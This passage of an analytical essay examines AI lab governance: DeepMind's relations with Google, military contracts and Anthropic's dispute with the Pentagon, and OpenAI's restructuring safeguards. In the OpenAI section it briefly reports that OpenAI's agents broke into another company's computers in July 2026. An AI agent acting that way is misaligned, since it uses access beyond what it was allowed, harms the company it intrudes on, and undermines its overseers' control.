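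Bracken was right about the powers. In November 2018 Google announced a health division, and five days later news emerged that it would absorb DeepMind's. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data for other products. The reorganisation also ended the panel after two and a half years. The applied work went to Google Health and the research returned to the main lab. Huppert writes that neither has used an equivalent approach.

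Huppert calls the panel "an excellent experiment" and credits it with changing how DeepMind Health gathered clinical evidence and involved patients. But he also notes that because the reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could tell them about its own work but not about Alphabet's plans. They could examine Streams in detail without learning that Google was about to take over the division. A similar panel for AGI would have the same problem if it could examine the lab but not the parent company.

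### The end of the talks and the merger with Google Brain

When Hodson wrote in 2019, DeepMind's main ally was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google who was then chief executive of Alphabet. Page was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. He stepped down that December, and Pichai, who had objected to Project Mario, took over Alphabet while continuing to run Google.

In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. DeepMind's managers had wanted an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which excerpts The Wall Street Journal's report. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) explains that the options had included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of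 Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Hodson's sources had described a very different panel, on which all three founders had seats.

*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that Google pays for DeepMind's large losses and wants to make money from the lab's researchers. This fits the critics' view better than the view that competition is to blame. Google refused DeepMind more independence about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, when Google wasn't trying to catch up with anyone in AI. It did have rivals in cloud computing, and Pichai had mentioned that business in his objection, but those rivals weren't forcing Google to absorb the lab quickly.

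In April 2023 Google responded to competition by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, which Jeff Dean had co-founded. The two labs had worked separately for nine years after Google bought DeepMind, but ChatGPT made that duplication look expensive. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) calls the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race.

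The merger ended Hassabis's hopes of independence but increased his power within Google, because he ran the combined lab and led the work on Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products. *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup* reports his view that the lab caught up by pooling Google's AI resources, including scarce computing power, and by working with a startup's focus and pace. Yet he would have preferred a slower, CERN-like effort. Although he may have made Google more careful, being inside the company also gave him a reason to hurry.

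### The change of August 2026

Pichai had begun building a second line of authority a year before Hassabis gave up his post. Reuters (2025) reported that in June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California. He reported directly to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

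On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. According to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. He told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture".

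Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), saw the announcement as a sign that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They said the lab was losing some of its independence because it had lost a chief executive and not gained a new one. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California, saying that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Kavukcuoglu.

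Alternatively, little may have changed that day. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. But this gives Google's denial little support, because one of the engineers told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Peers may be describing a transfer of power that was mostly complete by August.

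The new arrangement matters most when the lab and its parent disagree. Before August, if Pichai had asked Kavukcuoglu for a product and Hassabis had asked him for a long research project, the two chief executives would have had to settle the matter between them. Now Kavukcuoglu answers only to Pichai. Hassabis can advise them both, but it is unclear what he can block. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* notes that DeepMind has not traditionally had a chairman separate from its executives, so there is no precedent.

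*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the reasons for the change are also disputed. Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months late, and Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about fundamental research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave. If Shipper is right, Google faced a trade-off and chose the commercial option. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026), which quotes Shipper, adds that Google did not attribute the change to the delays.

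An engineer's account casts doubt on Shipper's explanation. The engineer told Nolan that Google had neglected coding because it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Those are commercial aims too, so Google may have fallen behind because it backed the wrong products rather than because Hassabis put science first.

Hassabis also wrote in August that AGI felt "close at hand". If the 2014 agreement is still in force, its Ethics Board should soon have AGI to control. DeepMind, which once negotiated for nine-member boards, would then depend on a contract more than twelve years old, and the lab's chief negotiator no longer runs it.

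### What a seat at the table has changed

Mallaby reports that Hassabis came to think trust and presence do more for safety than governance structures. On this view, a safety-minded scientist who is present when Google makes decisions can achieve more than a board that meets a few times a year. Anthropic makes the same bet about the AI industry, that safety-minded people can achieve more by taking part in it.

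OpenAI's history supports him, since its board's legal power to dismiss Sam Altman was of little use once Microsoft and most of the staff backed Altman. The health panel's powers did not protect it from a reorganisation either. A trusted colleague can also raise a concern early in planning, whereas a board may not see the plan until a launch date is set and changing course would be expensive.

But trust depends on particular people, and DeepMind lost an ally when Page stepped down. No rule obliged Pichai to share Page's sympathies, whereas a board seat would have outlasted both men's tenures. The collapse of Project Mario was as much a failure of persuasion as of governance, because Hassabis couldn't get Google to accept the board he asked for. It therefore doesn't show whether that board would have worked.

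It is also doubtful that Hassabis has the advantage of being present. An engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office, whereas Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, was "incredibly hands-on" with the company's AI work. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. His new job might give him more time with Pichai, with whom he will work on AGI strategy, but it takes him further from the people who build the models.

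His influence is easiest to see in the lab's research. For years Google paid for work on games and biology that had no obvious product, including AlphaFold, and it kept the lab in London as he wanted. An ordinary corporate lab without him would probably have done less of this kind of research. But Google gave up little by supporting it. DeepMind's loss in 2017 was about a third of one per cent of Alphabet's revenue that year, and its victories at Go brought Google publicity that would have been hard to buy through advertising.

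DeepMind usually lost when it wanted something that would have reduced Google's control. Google refused to give it an independent board and took over its health division. It is harder to say whether DeepMind also lost in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons, because Hassabis publicly supported the decision. He may have changed his mind about weapons, or he may have judged that opposing the decision would use up influence he needed for something else. Outsiders cannot tell whether a leader who doesn't object is saving his influence for an important fight or has none.

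A release that Google delayed because Hassabis had asked for more safety tests would be much better evidence. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delay on its coding abilities. There may have been such cases that nobody outside Google knows about. A weakness of relying on private influence is that, even when it works, neither the public nor a government deciding whether to regulate can tell.

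His new role may be more visible. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the lab opened an institute in September to consider what should follow AGI, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth it brings. The institute could influence governments and other labs. But Google gives up little by publishing ideas about sharing the gains, and a decision to give up some of its own gains would be better evidence of its priorities.

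### What the failed talks prove about motives

The founders' persistence suggests that they cared who would control AGI. The sale had already made them rich, with Hassabis's stock worth perhaps £100 million by Hodson's estimate, and they were unlikely to seek a legal form designed for nonprofits to get richer. But Project Mario would also have given their lab three seats on a board with authority over what they expected to be the most important technology in history. As with Brockman and Sutskever's objections to Musk, the founders would have wanted the same thing whether they were protecting the mission or their own position.

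They faced a harder choice when Google said no. Hassabis could have resigned and started again with outside money, but he would have lost his models, his computers and probably many of his staff. He stayed. He may have thought he could do more good at Google than at a small new lab, or he may not have wanted to give up Google's resources. His decision fits either explanation, and he may not be able to tell the two motives apart himself.

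Google could have refused for reasons other than greed. A public-spirited executive might also have hesitated to hand AGI to nine unelected people, and Alphabet's directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were paying $15 billion and giving up control of a technology central to the business. But the objection Mallaby attributes to Pichai was about search and cloud computing, which supports the critics' view that commercial interests decided the matter.

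The length of the talks is hard to interpret. Google might have been undecided, as the term sheet suggests. But it also had less to lose by negotiating than by losing the team, and the founders had a reason to stay as long as they thought a deal was possible. Hodson heard that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with all their money from the sale, which suggests that the company cared a good deal about keeping them.

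On the day Hassabis changed jobs, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports Dean as saying that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power.

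Dean therefore got a separate company with a public purpose and Google's support, which was much of what DeepMind's founders had wanted. But he was starting something new, while they had asked Google to give up control of a lab it already owned and expected to need. Google appears willing to pay for a lab that sets its own priorities, as long as Google's search and cloud businesses don't depend on it.

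## Military contracts as a test of stated limits

When DeepMind's founders sold their lab in 2014, Google promised to keep the lab's technology out of military use. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, and Anthropic was the only one to refuse.

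AI companies are usually hard to compare because they face different decisions at different times. In this case, the Pentagon wanted nearly the same terms from six companies within a few months, and several of them had at some point published limits on military work. In 2025 it had already given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements with the same ceiling of $200 million each. But some companies had more to lose than others, and Google had withdrawn its published limit more than a year before it signed.

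### Google's pledge and its removal

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June, Google published its AI Principles, which listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

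The pledge may have cost Google a large contract. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also said it lacked the government certifications for some of the work, so it might have lost anyway.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. This is a reasonable argument for selling to democratic armed forces, but a much weaker one for dropping the promise about surveillance, because a democracy shouldn't need surveillance that violates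 international norms. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular product.

Google therefore dropped its limit before the Pentagon threatened any company over such limits. In January 2024, OpenAI had also deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies. By 2026, neither company had to break a published ban on military work to accept the Pentagon's terms.

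### The demand for any lawful use

*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Northern District of California's ruling in one of two lawsuits over the dispute, describes Anthropic's work as a military supplier before the dispute. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

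In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Such wording leaves the limits to laws that Congress mostly wrote before these systems existed. An agency can legally buy location records from data brokers, for example, and an AI model could use them to profile each of millions of people, whose movements a few analysts could never read. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons either, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them.

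Dario Amodei and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged drafts for three months. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from everyone who worked with the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

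Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

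Google's deal also contains some restrictions. Nolan reports that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". A restriction can have little effect if the same contract permits every lawful use, because the customer can argue that anything legal is allowed. Anthropic's restrictions had no technical enforcement either. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's promise to observe its two prohibitions, though it had grounds for a complaint if the Pentagon broke them.

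### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is about 0.7% of the company's annualized revenue in February, which Particle News, a news aggregator, puts at roughly $14 billion. Giving up so small a share would be weak evidence that Anthropic values its stated limits over profit.

Hegseth's threat was far more serious. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to make its losses sound large. But even a one-in-four chance of losing $2 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, five times the yearly value of the contract. Anthropic had heard the threat two days before it refused, so it could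 expect a loss of about that size when it decided.

The actual losses seem to have been much smaller. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, although Hegseth's post had ordered contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

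By June, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion, and Audacy reported a valuation of $965 billion. The government argued that this growth showed it had done the company little harm. Judge Rita Lin replied that the company had been growing under the protection of her 26 March injunction.

Anthropic lost much of its military business. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

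### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued twice. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge one exclusion in a federal appeals court in Washington and the other in California.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August, largely for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
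| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Practical effect | Blocks the wider federal ban and the order to contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain |
| Latest step | Judge granted a permanent injunction | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that the Pentagon had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions were in force, and that on the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

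The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about a supplier that builds its own values into its product. Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what the Pentagon needed. The record in the California case makes both problems seem less serious. In the incident it describes, the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation.

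Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

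The disagreement also affects what we can learn about Anthropic. If the California court is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it refused quietly, and arguing in public brought it further losses. Its decision to argue publicly could be a sign of principle or of a taste for publicity. If the Washington court is right, the refusal alone was enough to bring on the exclusion, and a quieter company would have lost the Pentagon's business too.

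### Protest inside Google

Google signed its military contract in April, after its executives had seen what happened to Anthropic. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Sundar Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow. Google had changed course after a 2018 protest drew several thousand signatures at what was then a much smaller company, but this time it kept the contract.

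Alex Turner resigned in June after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger. He had argued against it internally for months and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Hassabis recommends being inside the company, but that did not help Turner in this case. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left over existing military contracts, not over fears of a future catastrophe.

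In May, other employees in London began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab. Nolan traces the effort to the removal of the weapons pledge. Some organisers also object to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract of about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

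The talks went badly, and on 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes a union officer's complaint that management had treated the meetings as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

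*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers expected a union vote soon. Steinhorn writes that the union would represent 1,200 people, while Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armed forces automate killing. Winning the vote wouldn't give them that right, because British law would require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. They would still have to persuade it to discuss weapons. Their main advantage is that Google would struggle to replace them and rival labs would gladly hire them.

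Google has made two smaller concessions to its staff, though neither proves much. In November it agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but a new law had given unions a right of entry (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). DeepMind employees protested against a contract clause that bans them for life from disparaging the company, which they feared could silence warnings about AI risks. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*).

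### The case for selling to the Pentagon

None of this proves that the companies that signed betrayed the public. A democracy needs armed forces, and better AI could help them defend people and make fewer mistakes. Warships already carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles because a human operator would be too slow. A supplier that forbids all autonomous weapons might rule out a defence like this that would save a ship's crew.

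Elected governments also have a better claim than executives to decide how a country fights. Amodei accepts this in principle, and wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its prohibitions. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policies, but even an offer to grant exceptions leaves the supplier to decide when they are needed.

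However, a supplier can decline to sell something without taking command of the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon was always free to choose one. The appeal to democracy is even weaker for surveillance, because the government would be monitoring the voters who are supposed to control it.

Anthropic's record also makes it a poor example for opponents of military AI to cite. It promotes itself as the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, and says in its statement on the designation that it has "supported American warfighters since June 2024". It refused two uses of Claude but allowed many others that DeepMind's protesters would probably reject.

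### What the decisions reveal about motives

Anthropic's refusal is one of the better pieces of evidence that a frontier lab will risk a lot of money to keep a limit it has set. The company knew the penalty and had a deadline, and it could have avoided the worst of the threat by signing what its rivals signed. On this question, at least, the prediction that all labs will behave like ordinary profit-seeking companies was wrong.

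Commercial motives could still explain the refusal. Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab, so it might have lost customers and staff by giving in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, which suggests that the refusal impressed people Anthropic might want to hire. Several AlphaFold researchers, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, left DeepMind for Anthropic later in the year. But the DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed such departures on aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich when a lab went public. Anthropic would also have been reckless to count on goodwill to make up for losing every customer with a military contract.

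Anthropic may also have been able to refuse because Claude was so capable. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", and within two months of the ban the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's next model, Mythos. A lab with a weaker model would have had less reason to expect the government to return. This fits the view that a leading company can act on its principles more easily than one struggling to keep up.

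The other companies' motives are harder to determine. Google's contract, at $100 million a year, is worth about 0.025% of Alphabet's revenue, so the money can hardly explain the decision. Google had more to fear from a designation, because an order like Hegseth's would have required every military contractor to stop buying its cloud services and advertising. Its leaders may also believe what Hassabis and Manyika wrote about democracies. If Google would have signed without payment, it did not have to choose between revenue and its principles.

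Competition gave all of them another reason to sign. Once one company accepts the Pentagon's terms, another company that refuses does little to prevent the uses it objects to. In the earlier formula, *m* shrinks while the cost stays the same. If all six had refused, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or do without the best models, but an agreement to refuse would have invited an antitrust case.

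In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that legal design helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers, although both are public benefit corporations. OpenAI can present a Pentagon contract as income for its charitable parent, they argue, whereas Anthropic has no such justification for a contract that conflicts with its mission. Their explanation is plausible, but the two companies also have different leaders, and Amodei had been writing about the dangers of AI surveillance for some time. With only one decision from each company, we can't separate the effect of the structure from that of the people in charge.

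Improvements in AI may also affect Anthropic's two objections differently. It opposes mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights, and a better model would only make that surveillance more effective. Its objection to autonomous weapons rests largely on reliability, since it told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet be trusted with such decisions. If its tests one day show that Claude makes fewer mistakes than soldiers in choosing targets, Anthropic will have to decide whether it has any other reason to refuse.

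## Do legal structures make the mission count? OpenAI and Anthropic

Eldar and Ørberg think legal design helped determine how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon. Both companies have worked hard on that design to protect their missions from investors who want something else. But a safeguard works only if someone has the power to stop a decision, hears about it in time and is willing to use that power against colleagues. That person also has to keep the job afterwards, and most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 did not.

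### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, the strictest legal form available to it. A nonprofit has no owners and can't pay its profits to insiders. If it closes or changes form, its assets must stay in charitable use. State attorneys general can sue to enforce these rules, because the people a charity serves generally can't sue themselves.

When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it kept the nonprofit in control. Investors accepted a cap on their returns, had no vote on the board, and were told in their agreement that they should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". In principle, the nonprofit's directors could have withdrawn the subsidiary's best-selling product because they thought it was bad for humanity, and the investors would have had little ground to complain.

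On 17 November 2023, four directors used their power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy employees' equity at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

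The directors gave way because OpenAI without its staff would have been nearly worthless to humanity as well as to investors. No court or shareholder vote overruled them. Money was one of the employees' motives, but many also trusted Altman, and the directors never explained in detail what he had done wrong. To control a company whose researchers are hard to replace, a board needs their support as well as the legal right to dismiss their boss.

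### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI's first plan for its new structure would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to Delaware News (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could resist because the business was a charitable asset. OpenAI changed the plan, and in October 2025 the attorneys general agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to the new version. Most of these conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

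In safety and security decisions, directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the earlier example of the model ready in March, they would have to ignore the $50 million cost of waiting, which directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh against the danger. The rule removes *p* from the earlier formula and leaves only *m*.

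However, money can still affect the director's decision through *m*. If she believes OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of careless rivals, she can conclude that losing customers to one of them would be bad for humanity, and vote for March without breaking the rule. Altman accepts this argument that profit serves the mission. A court would struggle to tell whether she was considering humanity's losses or the shareholders'.

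The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has what the agreement calls "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the Group but can attend every meeting of the Group's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.

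OpenAI has not said publicly where it draws the line around "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. A contract that lets a military use a model for any lawful purpose could count as a safety decision or as a sale, and that classification determines whether directors may consider the revenue.

The agreement also makes it harder for OpenAI to abandon the structure quietly. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its sole right to appoint the Group's directors. The attorney general can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco.

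But only OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general are parties to the agreement, so customers can't sue under it, and the two parties can end it at any time by written consent. If OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes. The safeguard therefore depends on how future attorneys general respond if OpenAI, a large employer in their state, says it needs more freedom.

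### How the committee has used its power

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions and requests for data had held up releases at other times, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that a legal safeguard at a frontier lab has changed what the lab did. Kolter was in a position to know, and he was under oath. But his account leaves out how long the delays lasted and what OpenAI lost by waiting. If each delay lasted three days, OpenAI's managers had little reason to resist. They may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asks only for what they will readily give. A case in which management fought for a release and lost would be much stronger evidence.

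Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation has hired people to make grants, but found no public evidence that it has staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The committee consists of part-time directors, who have to review the work of a company that releases models every few months and whose agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of that incident, but outsiders don't know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

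*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, says the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The agreement's wording is less specific, requiring the Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could ask for twenty safety engineers to work for the committee, and the Group would have to justify a refusal to that board. If the committee is short of staff, the Foundation has probably not pressed for more.

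The agreement also requires the Group to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, and it is unclear whether the Group has published it. Kolter's testimony became public only because Musk sued, so a report listing the committee's interventions, with dates and reasons, would be a large improvement.

### Two directors out of eleven

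A likely reason the Foundation hasn't pressed harder is that nine of its eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who didn't. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find a second such director, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that this met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum".

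The overlap matters most for the Foundation's strongest power, dismissing the Group's directors. If Christiano proposed removing the Group's whole board, nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding on their own positions. He and Kolter would need four of the nine to reach a majority of six. The agreement addresses this by requiring the nine to take annual training on the duties they owe to each board.

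Having some directors on both boards can help the Foundation stay informed, but it needs far fewer than nine shared directors out of eleven for that. A board of outsiders only depends on managers to tell it what is happening, and the directors in 2023 complained that Altman had not been open with them. A director on both boards would hear about a launch while it was still easy to change.

Several directors also have outside business interests. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The two directors who joined in July 2026 run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies.

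### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it instead, which few companies would promise. The Charter suggests that this might apply when the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. If OpenAI kept the promise at that point, it would give up most of its future revenue.

The agreement with California requires the Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the Group will use to carry out the mission. But the agreement doesn't specify who decides when a rival is close enough to AGI or careful enough. OpenAI can always reply that its own models are just as close, or that the rival doesn't share its values. OpenAI's relations with Anthropic, the obvious candidate, are poor, as Amodei's remark about "safety theater" suggests.

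It is also unclear which duty would apply to directors. If stopping competition counts as a safety decision, they may consider only the mission, and the Charter is a good guide to it. If it counts as business strategy, they must also weigh the interests of shareholders who invested in a company that competes. A pact between the two leading labs to stop competing might also break antitrust law, though a takeover or a government program could avoid some of the difficulty.

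Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to state in its annual report whether it still stands by the promise and how it has prepared to keep it. This is a modest request, because a company that meant to hand over its computers and researchers would need a plan for customers, staff and investors, and could describe that plan without naming a rival.

### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Musk's lawsuit was the largest attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's original mission. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars and argued that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves by using his donations to build a commercial company. OpenAI replied that he had known about its plans and had wanted control of a for-profit version himself. The founders' emails from 2017 support this account.

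Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The law gives people a few years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's investment in 2019, but Musk did not file the federal case until August 2024.

The outcome left open whether Musk's donations created a trust with enforceable terms, whether the founders broke any promise to him, and whether a charity may turn its main project into a business of this kind. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can fairly cite the outcome or the trial evidence as proof of whether the company kept faith with its donors. Musk said he would appeal, and federal appeals often take more than a year. If he wins the appeal, he will probably get another chance to argue his claims rather than a ruling that they were right.

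The deadline also makes it risky to rely on donors to protect a mission. OpenAI changed in steps over ten years, and a donor who objected to an early step would have had little damage to complain about. By the time the damage looked serious, it was too late to sue over the early steps. Attorneys general are better placed to act because they can review a change before it happens.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

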